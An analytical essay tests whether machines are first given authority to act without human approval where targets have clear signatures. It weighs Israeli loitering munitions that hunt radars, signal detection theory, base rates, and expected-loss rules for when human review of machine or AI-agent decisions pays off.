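# Does autonomy arrive first where the target signal is unambiguous?

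## The hypothesis and its argument

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes two loitering munitions, expendable armed aircraft that circle an area until they find a target and then dive into it. The older one, the Harpy, targets radars and may dive on one that no person picked. IAI describes it as "fully autonomous and independent" in its sales brochure *HARPY* (2025). The later Harop carries a camera and attacks tanks, command posts and supply depots. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) advertises "man-in-the-loop attack", meaning that an operator supervises remotely and can call off the dive.

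The pair suggests the hypothesis that people first let machines act without asking where the things they act on have clean, machine-readable signatures. Permission would come later, or never, where the machine has to pick its object out of a confusing scene. A signature is the set of measurable features by which a machine recognises an object, such as a radar's frequency and the timing of its pulses. The hypothesis applies well beyond weapons, since a market order or a line of code arrives in a form that a computer can read exactly, but most of its vocabulary comes from military writing.

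### Permission and ability

The hypothesis concerns delegated authority, meaning permission for a machine to take a consequential action without a person approving that action. Capability is what a machine can do in a test, whether or not anyone lets it act alone. The two often differ. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Obama, started out as an Army air defender in the Cold War. The Hawk anti-aircraft missiles of that time had an automatic mode that "we never used", he recalls in *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons by Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on them. Kendall could imagine turning the mode on only in an extreme situation, when people could not keep up.

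Newer hardware shows the same gap. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the American defence firm Anduril sells Altius drones that can recognise and track targets on their own and would count as autonomous weapons by some measures. But the operator reportedly still decides whether each attack goes ahead.

The hypothesis is hard to test because brochures are evidence of what a weapon can do, but armies seldom publish the rules of engagement that govern what it is authorized to do. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, compiled public information on 24 loitering munitions and warned that they could not know whether armies had used the autonomous features.

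In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2015) define three terms for how much of a decision a person keeps. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for a person. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the action and nobody can intervene. A machine has delegated authority as soon as the person moves from "in" to "on". The supervisor may then be too late to stop a particular action. Scharre and Horowitz point out that crews of fast defensive weapons may be unable to prevent a wrong shot, only the one after it.

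Authority also belongs to a function and never to a whole machine, so calling a machine "autonomous" means little without naming the task it may do alone. Scharre and Horowitz compare a land mine with a toaster. Both run on simple mechanical switches and work with the human out of the loop once someone has set them, but the toaster is no cause for concern because it only browns bread. A thermostat runs unsupervised while the owner is away, but it controls only the heating. A self-driving car steers itself to a destination that the passenger chose. Authority doesn't depend on sophistication either, since a crude weapon may fire without approval while a sophisticated one may need it for every shot.

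For weapons, the relevant function is choosing the particular target. When a pilot fires a radar-homing missile at a known enemy radar, the missile steers itself after launch and the pilot can no longer control it, but the pilot chose the target. The people who launch a Harpy may know only that there are probably radars somewhere in the area, as Scharre explained in a Carnegie Council talk about the book *Army of None*.

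### Targets that give themselves away

*Army of None* distinguishes between cooperative and non-cooperative targets, and the hypothesis rests on this distinction. In military jargon, a cooperative target is one that is emitting a signal, even if its operators don't want it to be found. A radar has to send out energy to detect anything, and this reveals its position, which Scharre compares to waving a flashlight in the dark. A weapon only has to detect that signal and home in on it. Non-cooperative targets emit no signal. They include tanks, artillery, mobile missile launchers, submarines running quietly, and any radar that its crew has switched off. Finding them usually means sending out radar or sonar pulses and picking the echo out of the clutter, which is everything else in the scene that might be mistaken for the target.

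Some silent targets are much harder to detect than others. A ship on a flat sea or an aircraft in an empty sky is fairly easy to pick out. A moving vehicle shifts the frequency of the radar echo, which distinguishes it from the ground behind it. A parked tank among trees is much harder to find, and Scharre likens such targets to a deer hiding in the woods. Even in the open, telling friend from foe can be difficult, and the hypothesis depends on identification. A signal that reveals a target's position shortens the search, but it can replace the human check only if it also establishes what the target is.

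Kendall came close to stating the hypothesis for radars. He was one of three senior officials whose agreement Pentagon rules required before anyone could develop a new kind of autonomous weapon. In Scharre's paraphrase, Kendall saw autonomous attack on enemy radars as fairly straightforward and did not expect many people to object. He thought it could happen "relatively soon".

Scharre records no reason for this view. The clean signature might explain why few people would object, but so might the facts that a military radar is equipment rather than a person, that it has few civilian uses, and that destroying it protects pilots. Kendall was also predicting a reaction rather than reporting a decision, since he told Scharre that no weapon had yet come close to triggering the review.

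Another of Kendall's examples counts against the hypothesis. On a visit to Israel, he watched a tank's protection system automatically intercept a rocket-propelled grenade, and he wondered about automating the next step, firing back at wherever the shot came from. A machine might locate that spot very precisely, but Kendall was troubled that the return fire could kill whoever was in its path. He also saw a risk in holding back, since firing back quickly might prevent a second shot.

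### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. People delegate authority when letting a machine act unreviewed costs less than reviewing its actions.
2. The main cost of acting unreviewed is misidentification, in which the machine acts on the wrong thing.
3. Misidentification is rarest where objects carry exact signatures.
4. No other factor regularly reverses the order that signatures would produce.

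Human review takes attention and time, and in war it also needs a radio link that an enemy can jam. Bob Work, the Pentagon's second-ranking official from 2014 to 2017, said in a 2016 interview that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine. He then made an exception for things that move faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare, where waiting for a person would mean losing the engagement.

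The premise about cost can become true by definition. Someone who holds that a machine must never decide to kill could call every unreviewed strike infinitely costly, and then no decision anyone made could contradict the premise. The premise can be tested only if an outsider could estimate the costs beforehand, such as staff hours, missed targets and wrong hits. The expected number of wrong hits depends largely on precision, the share of a machine's alarms that are real targets.

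Work's remarks to Scharre also support the view that misidentification is the main worry. He said that before firing a weapon that searches an area on its own, commanders would ask whether they could accept the risk of it attacking friendly forces. If they were fairly sure that no friendly forces were there, they could let the weapon decide. But a weapon with mediocre recognition does little harm where there is nothing else to hit, so the decision to delegate authority might depend as much on the area being empty as on the target's signal being clear.

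The argument also loses some force to the extent that operators are there to watch for bystanders, because misidentification is then not the main problem. In Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*, an unnamed IAI source says that the Harop replaced the Harpy's radar seeker with a camera and put an operator into the attack loop, which greatly helped to avoid collateral damage. Collateral damage could mean that a weapon strikes a farm lorry it took for an army truck, or that it strikes the right truck while a family is walking past. An exact target signature would prevent only the first of these.

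The link between exact signatures and few mistakes is the best supported of the four premises. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to improve automatic target recognition in radar images, it described the existing false alarm rate as "unacceptably high" where there are many decoys and a lot of background traffic. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets wrongly marked as targets. But DARPA was describing human analysts as well as machines. If people also do badly on unclear images, then sending every image to a person adds less safety than it seems to, and the case for keeping that person is weaker where the hypothesis expects it to be strong.

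How clear a signal is also depends on the system detecting it. In 2015 a Microsoft neural network made errors on 4.94 percent of a standard set of photographs, compared with an estimated 5.1 percent for people. Sorting clean photographs is far easier than finding a camouflaged gun, but the result shows that a scene can become clear to machines without changing.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that no other factor reverses the order set by signal clarity. Deciding whether to delegate means weighing the harm from acting without review against the burden of review, and signal clarity mainly affects the first. If the burden of review varies more between fields than the harm from mistakes does, autonomy will arrive first where review is most burdensome, however poor the signal is there.

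The severity of the harm can also matter, even when the target gives off the same signal. Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, a system that jammed enemy radars by itself needed no special approval. A system that selected and destroyed the same radars by itself fell outside the approved classes and needed the senior officials' review.

The law may rule out autonomy even where the signal is clear. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would forbid the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That ban would apply however clear the warning signal was. For other weapons the draft calls for supervision, a way to intervene and "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon already uses that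 phrase and has never clearly defined it. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment. Officials can therefore give weight to a clear signal, but they can also give more weight to speed, the stakes or how easily someone can check the result afterwards.

### A strong version and a weak one

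In its strong version, the hypothesis is that people hand tasks over to machines in order of how clearly the signal identifies the target, starting with the clearest. Repeated reversals of this order within one institution, where laws and budgets are much the same for every task, would refute the hypothesis, but a single reversal might be a fluke or the result of a badly dated record.

The land mine seems to be a counterexample to this version. It kills without human approval, it is far older than the Harpy, and its trigger cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Pressure on the plate is a clear signal of weight, but the hypothesis requires a signature that separates proper targets from everything else. If any threshold that a machine can measure counted as an exact signature, every automatic device would confirm the hypothesis and none could contradict it. Scharre and Horowitz explain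 that debates about autonomous weapons usually leave out mines because they are simple and predictable, and stay where people put them. Those are plausible reasons for tolerating a machine that acts alone, but none of them concerns the clarity of the signal.

The weak version treats clarity as one cause among several. Other things being equal, a task with a clearer signal is delegated sooner. The mine doesn't contradict this version, because other things were not equal. Evidence against it would have to come from close comparisons. Two tasks might match in speed, stakes and law but differ in clarity, and still receive the same authority at the same time. Or engineers might make a signal much clearer, for instance by fitting every object with an identifying transmitter, and find that permission to delegate did not change. If this happened repeatedly, clarity would not be affecting delegation.

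Comparing the Harpy with the Harop is a poor test of the hypothesis because they differ in what they attack and where, as well as in what they sense. IAI's smaller Mini Harpy allows a better comparison because it carries both a radar seeker and a camera. According to a press account that Watts and Bode cite, it can attack emitting targets by itself but relies on an operator's guidance against silent ones, which fits the hypothesis. But IAI now offers fully autonomous operation of the Mini Harpy as an option, and its product page does not restrict the option to targets that emit. The case for the hypothesis would be weaker if an army used that option against silent vehicles.

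Any such comparison needs a measure of signal clarity that does not depend on which tasks machines were allowed to do alone, such as error rates from tests. Otherwise it is too easy to infer that a signal was clear because people handed the task over. The comparison must also account for capability. The Harpy could find radars in the early 1990s, when software was far worse than people at recognising a tank in a cluttered image. No one could sensibly have given a camera-guided weapon the same freedom, so that early contrast may show only that machines did the easier job first. The informative cases are those where a machine can do both jobs reliably but people let it do only one without them.

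## What makes a signal clear enough to act on

A card payment reaches the bank as a short message with the amount, the shop and the time in fixed fields, and a computer reads it without error. But the same message can arrive whether the cardholder or a thief is buying the shoes. Calling such a signal "unambiguous" runs together four questions:

1. Is something there?
2. What kind of thing is it?
3. Is it a legitimate object of this action, for instance because it is hostile, fraudulent or unwanted?
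4. Did the action have the intended effect?

Comparing tasks by the clarity of their signals requires specifying which of these questions the signal settles. The answer is quite different for a radar, a card payment, a software bug and a person with a rifle.

### Presence, kind and legitimacy

Target recognition software handles the first two questions separately. *Automatic target recognition* (Schachter, 2020) describes one stage that detects objects and another that classifies them. Some machines only detect. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, mentions a sensor on Boeing's small ScanEagle drone that can tell water from everything else. It will find a lifeboat or a floating crate on the open sea but cannot tell them apart.

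A radar can be identified when it transmits, because its pulses can match a pattern on file. Software that looks for targets that don't transmit also compares what it senses with stored signatures, such as the shape and height of a tank or the sound of a submarine, but the match is looser. Schachter points out that some military vehicles share a chassis and others share a top, so from certain angles no classifier can tell them apart. A classifier that doesn't know the distance may not be able to tell a hummingbird from a helicopter.

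A payment is easy on both counts, and a software bug sometimes is. A crash shows that something is wrong, and the error message often identifies the kind of fault. A program that adds up a bill wrongly gives no sign of it. With the person carrying a rifle, a heat-sensing camera picks out the warm body against cold ground, but the rifle is harder to make out. Schachter remarks that a car's driver-assistance system will detect a pedestrian without reporting whether he is carrying a rifle, presumably because carmakers had no use for the information.

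Whether something is a legitimate target depends partly on facts outside the signal. For a radar, knowing the type is nearly enough. If only the enemy operates a certain air-defence radar, any radar of that type is hostile. But if both sides bought the same model, a machine could recognise it perfectly and still be unable to tell whose it was. By contrast, knowing exactly what kind of purchase a payment is for does little to show who made it. A bug lies somewhere in between, because odd behaviour in a program may be a fault, or it may be something the owner asked for and other programs now rely on.

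A person with a rifle could be a soldier, a hunter, a farmer guarding livestock or a soldier trying to surrender. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that robotic sentry guns were the only weapons using recognition software on people, and that the software could establish only that a target was human. The one exception they knew of was Samsung's SGR-A1, by then out of service, which could also detect arms raised in surrender. The best image software of the time could recognise that a man was running but not why. Image recognition has improved a great deal since, and a newer system could also use context, such as where the man came from and who is with him. But a sharper image doesn't help when a hunter and a fighter look the same and differ only in intent.

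To be exact in the sense the hypothesis requires, a signature must therefore settle this third question too. A machine that blocks fraud can read a payment perfectly, but this settles only the first two questions.

The fourth question is whether anyone can tell afterward that the action achieved its purpose. If a radar falls silent, the missile may have destroyed it or the crew may have switched it off. A bank that blocks a payment learns whether it stopped a fraud only if the cardholder tells it. A programmer can rerun the test that failed, often within seconds, although a pass confirms only what the test checks. After a fatal shooting, it may be impossible to establish that the man was a threat, even though his death is easy to confirm.

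Such checks also supply the error rates by which people judge a machine. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) compares how well different fields can establish the truth about past cases. Medicine does well because pathologists can examine tissue, although mostly from patients who seemed ill enough to need surgery. Lie detection does badly because courts make mistakes and even confessions may be false. The paper also warns against letting a test's own result help decide the truth, because this inflates the test's measured accuracy. For example, an army that counted everyone its weapon killed as a fighter would measure the weapon's precision as 100 percent.

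### Overlap and thresholds

Signal detection theory gives clarity an exact meaning. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the early 1950s, and psychologists soon adopted it. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) starts with an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it came from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. Mistakes are unavoidable because noise sometimes resembles a signal and can hide a weak one.

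Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, sets out the best way to decide. The observer answers "yes" to some inputs and "no" to the rest. The hit rate is the share of real signals that get a "yes", and the false alarm rate is the share of noise-only inputs that do. The observer should choose the "yes" inputs so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

hit rate − W × false alarm rate

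W is a number for how heavily false alarms weigh. Adding one more input to the "yes" group raises the hit rate by the likelihood of that input when a signal is present. It raises the false alarm rate by the likelihood of the same input when there is only noise. So the input belongs in the group exactly when

likelihood with a signal ÷ likelihood with noise alone ≥ W

The left side is the likelihood ratio, and W is the threshold. Two inputs with equal likelihood ratios should get the same answer, even if they look nothing alike.

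Tanner's "ideal observer" computes this ratio without error, but it needs the signal's details in advance. For a simple tone, these are its frequency, phase, loudness, starting time and duration. Human listeners fell short of the ideal, and Tanner traced part of the gap to imperfect memory for these details. In one experiment, the researchers played a loud tone that matched the signal's frequency, phase and timing, and listeners reported whether the signal had been added to it. Because they no longer had to remember pitch or timing, they performed like an observer who knows the signal but has some extra noise. A machine with a radar's pulse pattern on file has much the same advantage. A machine searching for a tank that could face any direction, and is perhaps under a net, has to allow for a huge range of possible signals, more of which will resemble the background.

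Swets and colleagues illustrate the threshold with pressure in the eye, a sign of glaucoma. In their invented figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma from 30 upwards will catch most cases but also wrongly diagnose some healthy patients. Moving the threshold above 40 avoids every false diagnosis but misses more of the sick. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a clearer signal, meaning evidence on which healthy and diseased eyes overlap less.

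Precision alone is a poor measure of clarity, because a machine could reach very high precision on an ambiguous signal by sounding the alarm only in the most obvious cases and missing the rest. A fair comparison holds the hit rate fixed. In tests of several hundred detection algorithms, Schachter counted how much clutter each one let through when it was finding 90 percent of the targets. Such a count would provide the independent measure of clarity needed to test the hypothesis.

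For judgments about people, the overlap can be large. CREATE (2022), a research centre on terrorism risk at the University of Southern California, expects any algorithm that flags air passengers for extra screening, however accurate, to give overlapping scores to dangerous and harmless people. Swets and colleagues report figures for a similar task, using a statistical rule to predict violence among 618 men from a maximum-security hospital in Canada. Over about seven years, 115 of the 209 men with high scores faced a new charge of violence or returned to the institution for a similar act, as did 76 of the 409 with low scores. These figures give a hit rate of 60 percent, a false alarm rate of 22 percent and a precision of 55 percent. The rule is clearly better than chance, but a machine that locked up every man with a high score would be wrong about almost half of them.

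### Rare targets

Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all objects that are targets. Suppose a machine examines 10 million objects, of which 1 percent are targets, and its hit rate is 99 percent. It marks 99,000 of the 100,000 targets. If its false alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, it also marks 99 of the 9.9 million other objects, and its precision is about 99.9 percent. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 100, it marks 99,000 other objects, and its precision falls to 50 percent, because the false alarm rate applies to 99 times as many objects as the hit rate does.

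The better machine's precision also falls when targets become rarer, even if the machine and the signature stay the same. If only one object in 10,000 is a target, the machine finds 990 targets and raises about 100 false alarms, so its precision falls to about 91 percent. Precision rises where there are few non-targets, as in the areas free of friendly forces that Bob Work had in mind.

Published accuracy figures often leave out the base rate. The psychologist Paul Meehl and a co-author complained that reports on psychological tests almost never gave it, so readers couldn't tell whether a test beat guessing the more common answer every time. Military figures can omit it too. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a reported accuracy of 94 percent for a robot's sensor that locates snipers and mortars by their fire. To work out how many of its alarms are real, a soldier would also need to know how often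 the sensor picks up other loud noises and how often it mistakes them for weapons fire. The sensor reports only a direction and a distance, and the troops do any shooting.

The base rate should affect where people set the threshold as well. Swets and colleagues give a formula, which they credit to Peterson and colleagues, for the threshold that yields the best average result:

W = (share of non-targets ÷ share of targets) × (stakes when no target is there ÷ stakes when one is)

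When an object is not a target, the stakes are the benefit of correctly holding back plus the harm of a false alarm. When it is a target, they are the benefit of a hit plus the harm of a miss. If the stakes are equal in both cases and 1 percent of objects are targets, the threshold W is 99, so the machine should sound the alarm only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely for a target as for a non-target.

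### When to act without review

After a machine raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether it may act at once or must wait for a person. Researchers have long framed this decision in terms of expected loss. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* recounts Chow's 1970 proposal that a classifier should abstain whenever its expected loss from deciding exceeds the loss from abstaining. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) used similar reasoning to choose between a person and a machine for detecting faults. Their method considers how often each misses faults or raises false alarms, the losses and benefits of each outcome, and how often faults occur.

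A simple version for delegated authority is to let the machine act unreviewed when

(1 − precision) × cost of a wrong action < cost of review + precision × loss from delay

The left side is the average loss per alarm if nobody checks, and the right side is the average loss if somebody does. The right side includes the burden of reviewing every alarm and the harm from delaying action on the correct ones. Wrong alarms add no other loss there because the rule assumes a perfect reviewer, who stops every wrong action and approves every correct one.

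Four cases show how the parts interact. Review costs 1 in each of them, and the other amounts are in the same unit.

| Precision | Cost of a wrong action | Loss from delay | Average loss without review | Average loss with review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | Act alone |
| 50% | 100 | 0 | 50 | 1 | Review |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 0 | 10 | 1 | Review |
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 50 | 101 | Act alone |

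The top two rows fit the hypothesis: they differ only in precision, and the machine acts alone only where the signal is clearer. The other two rows show that stakes and urgency can each outweigh clarity. In the third row, the signal is as clear as in the first, but a mistake is a hundred times worse, so a person is needed again. In the last row, half the alarms are false, but waiting is so harmful that the machine should act anyway.

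Rearranging the rule gives the lowest precision at which a machine should act alone:

(cost of a wrong action − cost of review) ÷ (cost of a wrong action + loss from delay)

If a wrong action causes a loss of 100 and delay causes none, the machine needs a precision above 99 percent. If the loss from a wrong action is 10,000, it needs 99.99 percent. In the last case 33 percent is enough. Even a small loss from delay can change the decision. The machine in the third row should act alone if that loss is more than about 9, which is less than a thousandth of the loss from a mistake. The machine in the top row should no longer act alone if it moves to the place where one object in 10,000 is a target, because its average loss without review rises from 0.1 to about 9.

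The same tradeoff between time and reliability appears in work on AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) compares an agent with a chatbot that leaves more of the work to the user. An agent that saves time and effort can be the better choice even if it fails somewhat more often.

Someone who refuses to weigh a wrongful death against delay can set a limit on errors instead. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) takes roughly this approach. The agent asks for help as rarely as it can while keeping down the rate of cases where it needed help and didn't ask. Under a fixed limit on wrong actions, speed could not justify autonomy for the machine in the last row. The hypothesis should therefore hold best in institutions that cap errors and worst in those that weigh errors against delay.

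Precision is an average over all of a machine's alarms, but an institution can let the machine act on the strongest ones and send the doubtful ones to a person. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that no single confidence level is generally right for every field on a form, because errors in some fields do more harm than errors in others. Where reviewers are scarce, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that they should take the cases where review helps most, and that each further review then helps less than the one before. Autonomy may therefore start with a task's easiest cases, well before anyone hands over the whole task.

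The rule also treats each action as separate, which suits a payment better than an agent whose later steps build on earlier ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for errors that spread through unreviewed work. In one of its examples, the expected harm from an unreviewed action is 80 percent of the cost of reviewing it. If errors did not spread, the agent should run without review, but because they do, total cost is lowest when about 92 percent of its actions are reviewed. The figures are illustrative and come from a conceptual model, but it is plausible that spreading errors justify more review in any job where later steps build on earlier mistakes.

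### Reviewers who err or approve by habit

Real reviewers let some mistakes through. Review then prevents only the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, so the left side of the rule shrinks to

share caught × (1 − precision) × cost of a wrong action

In the second row of the table, where half the alarms are false, even a reviewer who catches only one wrong action in 20 is worth having, because the review saves 2.5 per alarm and costs 1. In the third row, where one alarm in a thousand is false, the reviewer must catch more than a tenth of the wrong actions to be worthwhile. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives an equivalent condition in terms of the errors that remain after review. The machine in the third row is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, so review is worthwhile only if it brings that below 0.09 percent.

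Reviewers also stop correct actions, and this matters most when the machine is rarely wrong. In the third row, there are 999 correct alarms for every wrong one. Suppose the reviewer catches every wrong action but also stops one in a hundred correct ones, and each mistaken stop adds a loss of 1,000. The added loss is about 10 per alarm, which cancels everything the review saves.

A reviewer may fail to catch even a tenth of wrong actions, because someone who has approved hundreds of correct alarms in a row may stop looking closely. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents and start to click "approve" by reflex. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews get worse when requests come too often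 or under time pressure. By that account, ambiguous signals also tire reviewers, because they produce more alarms. In the example of 10 million objects, the machine with 50 percent precision raises 198,000 alarms, twice as many as the better one. An institution could measure the effect on its reviewers by adding known false alarms to the queue and counting how many they stop.

Schachter expects that if target recognisers become better than the people supervising them, those people will "inevitably defer". They would then be in the loop only "for ethical cover", and would make the weapon slower and less effective. It doesn't quite follow that supervision would be useless, because a person who makes more mistakes than the machine overall can still catch some of the machine's if they err on different cases. A recogniser might mistake a school bus for an army lorry because of its outline, while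 a person would notice the children getting on. But this only helps if the person is looking, since a reviewer who always defers adds delay without catching any mistakes.

Approval by habit also makes it hard to say when a decision was delegated. On paper the person still decides, but in practice the machine's choice always goes through, so anyone who relied on the written rules would date the change too late. The error could be largest where the signal is clearest, because a reviewer who almost never sees a false alarm has the least reason to keep checking.

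## Weapons that hunt radars

The original Harpy had no link through which an operator could choose its targets or approve its attacks, so launching one meant letting it attack any matching radar in its area. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, date the first such link to the early 2000s. IAI advertises "unmatched mission success in combat", but outside researchers can't confirm how armies have used the Harpy.

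### How the seeker recognises a radar

A radar sends out short pulses of radio energy and times their echoes. An anti-radar seeker is a receiver in the weapon's nose that picks up those pulses and transmits nothing itself. The pulses travel only one way to reach the seeker, so their strength falls with the square of the distance. The echo also has to travel back to the radar, so its strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. When the distance doubles, the seeker receives a quarter as much power, but the radar receives only a sixteenth. A seeker can therefore usually detect a radar well before the radar detects the weapon.

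A typical receiver of this kind measures the frequency of the radio wave, the width of each pulse (often around a millionth of a second) and the interval between pulses. Many radars may be transmitting at once, so software first sorts the pulses into groups that each seem to come from a single source. It then compares each group with a library of known radars. If the measurements fall within the limits for a radar on the target list, the weapon can attack.

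These measurements identify a radar well because they depend on the job it does. A simple radar waits for one pulse's echo before it sends the next, so the greatest distance it can measure without confusion is

speed of light × pulse interval ÷ 2

A radar that leaves a thousandth of a second between pulses can measure range unambiguously out to 150 kilometres. Radars that search the sky at long range need intervals at least that long, while those that guide missiles over short distances can use much shorter ones. More advanced radars vary their frequency and pulse interval, which makes their signals harder to match.

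To steer, the seeker compares the same pulse at two or more antennas. If the wave reaches the left antenna first, the radar lies to the left, and the weapon turns until the difference disappears. Steering this way doesn't require measuring the distance to the radar.

Details of particular seekers are mostly secret. Watts and Bode report only that the Harpy searches for radio frequencies its operators specify before launch. If it checked only frequency, its target signature would be much less exact than a full library match, because many different radars share the same bands.

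### Four minutes or several hours

The American HARM (High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile) also homes on radar signals, but a person decides which radar it attacks. Scharre and Horowitz attribute this difference to flight time. A HARM has a maximum range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it flies for about four and a half minutes. They give the Harpy a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours. Watts and Bode list the Harpy's flight time as nine hours.

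A pilot who fired a HARM without first choosing a radar would probably waste it, because the missile would run out of fuel before finding one. People launching a Harpy can leave the choice to the weapon because it has time to search.

The Harpy doesn't need a more advanced sensor for this. In the Second World War, the German Wren torpedo already ran straight for 400 metres and then steered itself towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew still had to find the ship, because the torpedo could not search for one. Scharre and Horowitz describe a similar limit in a later American bomb. It releases several smaller munitions that home in on separate tanks, but its flight is so short that the crew must already know where the tanks are.

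A HARM and a Harpy can receive the same pulses from the same radar, but a person picks the target only for the HARM. This is awkward for the hypothesis, because it shows that a clear signal is not enough for people to let a weapon choose its own target.

An exact signature may still be necessary, because a longer search exposes the weapon to more things it could mistake for a target. Suppose that a seeker wrongly matches one harmless transmitter in a thousand, and that its mistakes are independent. A missile that encounters five such transmitters has about a 0.5 percent chance of at least one false match, while a weapon that encounters 500 has a 39 percent chance. The second weapon would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 to bring its risk down to 0.5 percent. On this reasoning, an exact signature makes it tolerable to delegate targeting to a weapon whose long flight makes delegation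 useful.

An exact signature does not reduce the other risk of a long flight, that the target's surroundings will change. Bode and Watts argue that an attack is harder to predict when the weapon searches a larger area for longer. An army might know at launch that a radar stands alone in a field, but not whether a refugee convoy will be passing it three hours later.

### The first weapons that searched alone

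Israel developed the Harpy from its experience in the 1982 Lebanon war, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, who attribute Israel's success against Syrian air defences in the Bekaa Valley to a combination of anti-radar missiles and decoy drones. A radar's crew could switch off and wait for an ordinary anti-radar missile to miss. Armada International's *Weapons That Watch and Wait* explains that a loitering weapon can wait too. According to Watts and Bode, if the signal stops, the Harpy breaks off its dive and goes back to circling.

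So Israel had a tactical reason to automate the search, apart from how clear the signal was. Bode and Watts quote a description of the first loitering weapons as meant for targets "that you know are there, but not exactly where". That would fit a mobile missile launcher just as well as a radar, but the radar also emitted a signal that the simple electronics of the 1980s could recognise.

The United States developed a similar weapon, Tacit Rainbow, to circle and attack radars, but never deployed it. It did have a loitering anti-ship weapon, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, in its inventory in the 1980s, and withdrew it in the 1990s. By most accounts, this missile searched with its own radar, adapted from the older Harpoon missile, and also carried a passive receiver to detect ships' radars, so it could use a ship's transmissions without depending on them. A ship's radar echo stands out on open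 water, but a tanker's may look much like a warship's.

The Tomahawk is a problem for the strong version of the hypothesis, under which autonomous weapons should have targeted radars before ships. Boulanin and Verbruggen date the first generation of loitering weapons to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the Tomahawk was already in service. IAI, however, cites over 40 years of operational experience in its brochure, which would put the Harpy's beginnings in the mid-1980s or earlier. The dates are too imprecise to show which came first, but radar-hunting weapons clearly did not come long before ship-hunting ones.

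### Radars alone, tanks under supervision

Most loitering weapons in 2017 worked by remote control. Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey that year found only four operational ones that could find, track and attack a target on their own after launch, all Israeli: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG (a newer version that can fly longer and detect a wider range of frequencies) and the smaller Orbiter 1K.

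The original Harpy always attacked autonomously, while the other three also had a human-in-the-loop mode. Their autonomous mode seemed to be reserved for attacks on air defences, where they worked much like an anti-radar missile. Against targets such as armoured vehicles, armies seemed to prefer the supervised mode, in which an operator watches through the weapon's cameras and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. If the operator does so, the weapon goes back to circling, destroys itself or, in some cases, flies home.

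This is close to the test that the weak version needs, because the weapon stays the same and only the target changes. But Boulanin and Verbruggen described only how armies "seemed" to use the two modes, relying on press reports, and other sources disagree about the equipment. Watts and Bode list only cameras as the Harop's sensors, although some analysts they cite describe it as homing on radar signals. They also classify the Orbiter 1K as an anti-personnel weapon. If either weapon has no radar seeker, it can't be an example of autonomy that armies reserve for radar signals.

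The survey's one combat record doesn't show the expected split either. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Harops against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including artillery, air defence systems and a bus full of volunteers. It reportedly kept a human in the loop throughout, even for the air defences. This would fit the hypothesis if the air defences' radars were off or the Harop could not detect them, but Azerbaijan may simply have preferred to have a person choose the targets.

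The fate of five weapons that could search an area and pick their own targets gives a second, rougher test:

| Weapon | Country | Target | Outcome by 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Israel | Radars | In service and exported |
| Tacit Rainbow | United States | Radars | Never deployed |
| Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile | United States | Ships | In service in the 1980s, later withdrawn |
| LOCAAS | United States | Tanks | Cancelled after development from 1990 to 2007 |
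| Dual-Mode Brimstone | United Kingdom | Armoured vehicles | In service |

LOCAAS, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, is the most favourable case for the hypothesis. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that it had technical and cost problems, but that controversy over its autonomy was also a key reason for its cancellation. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times. Taken literally, that objection would also rule out the HARM, since a pilot cannot recall one after launch. The Air Force was probably more worried about the weapon choosing its own target, or about how long it would fly without human control.

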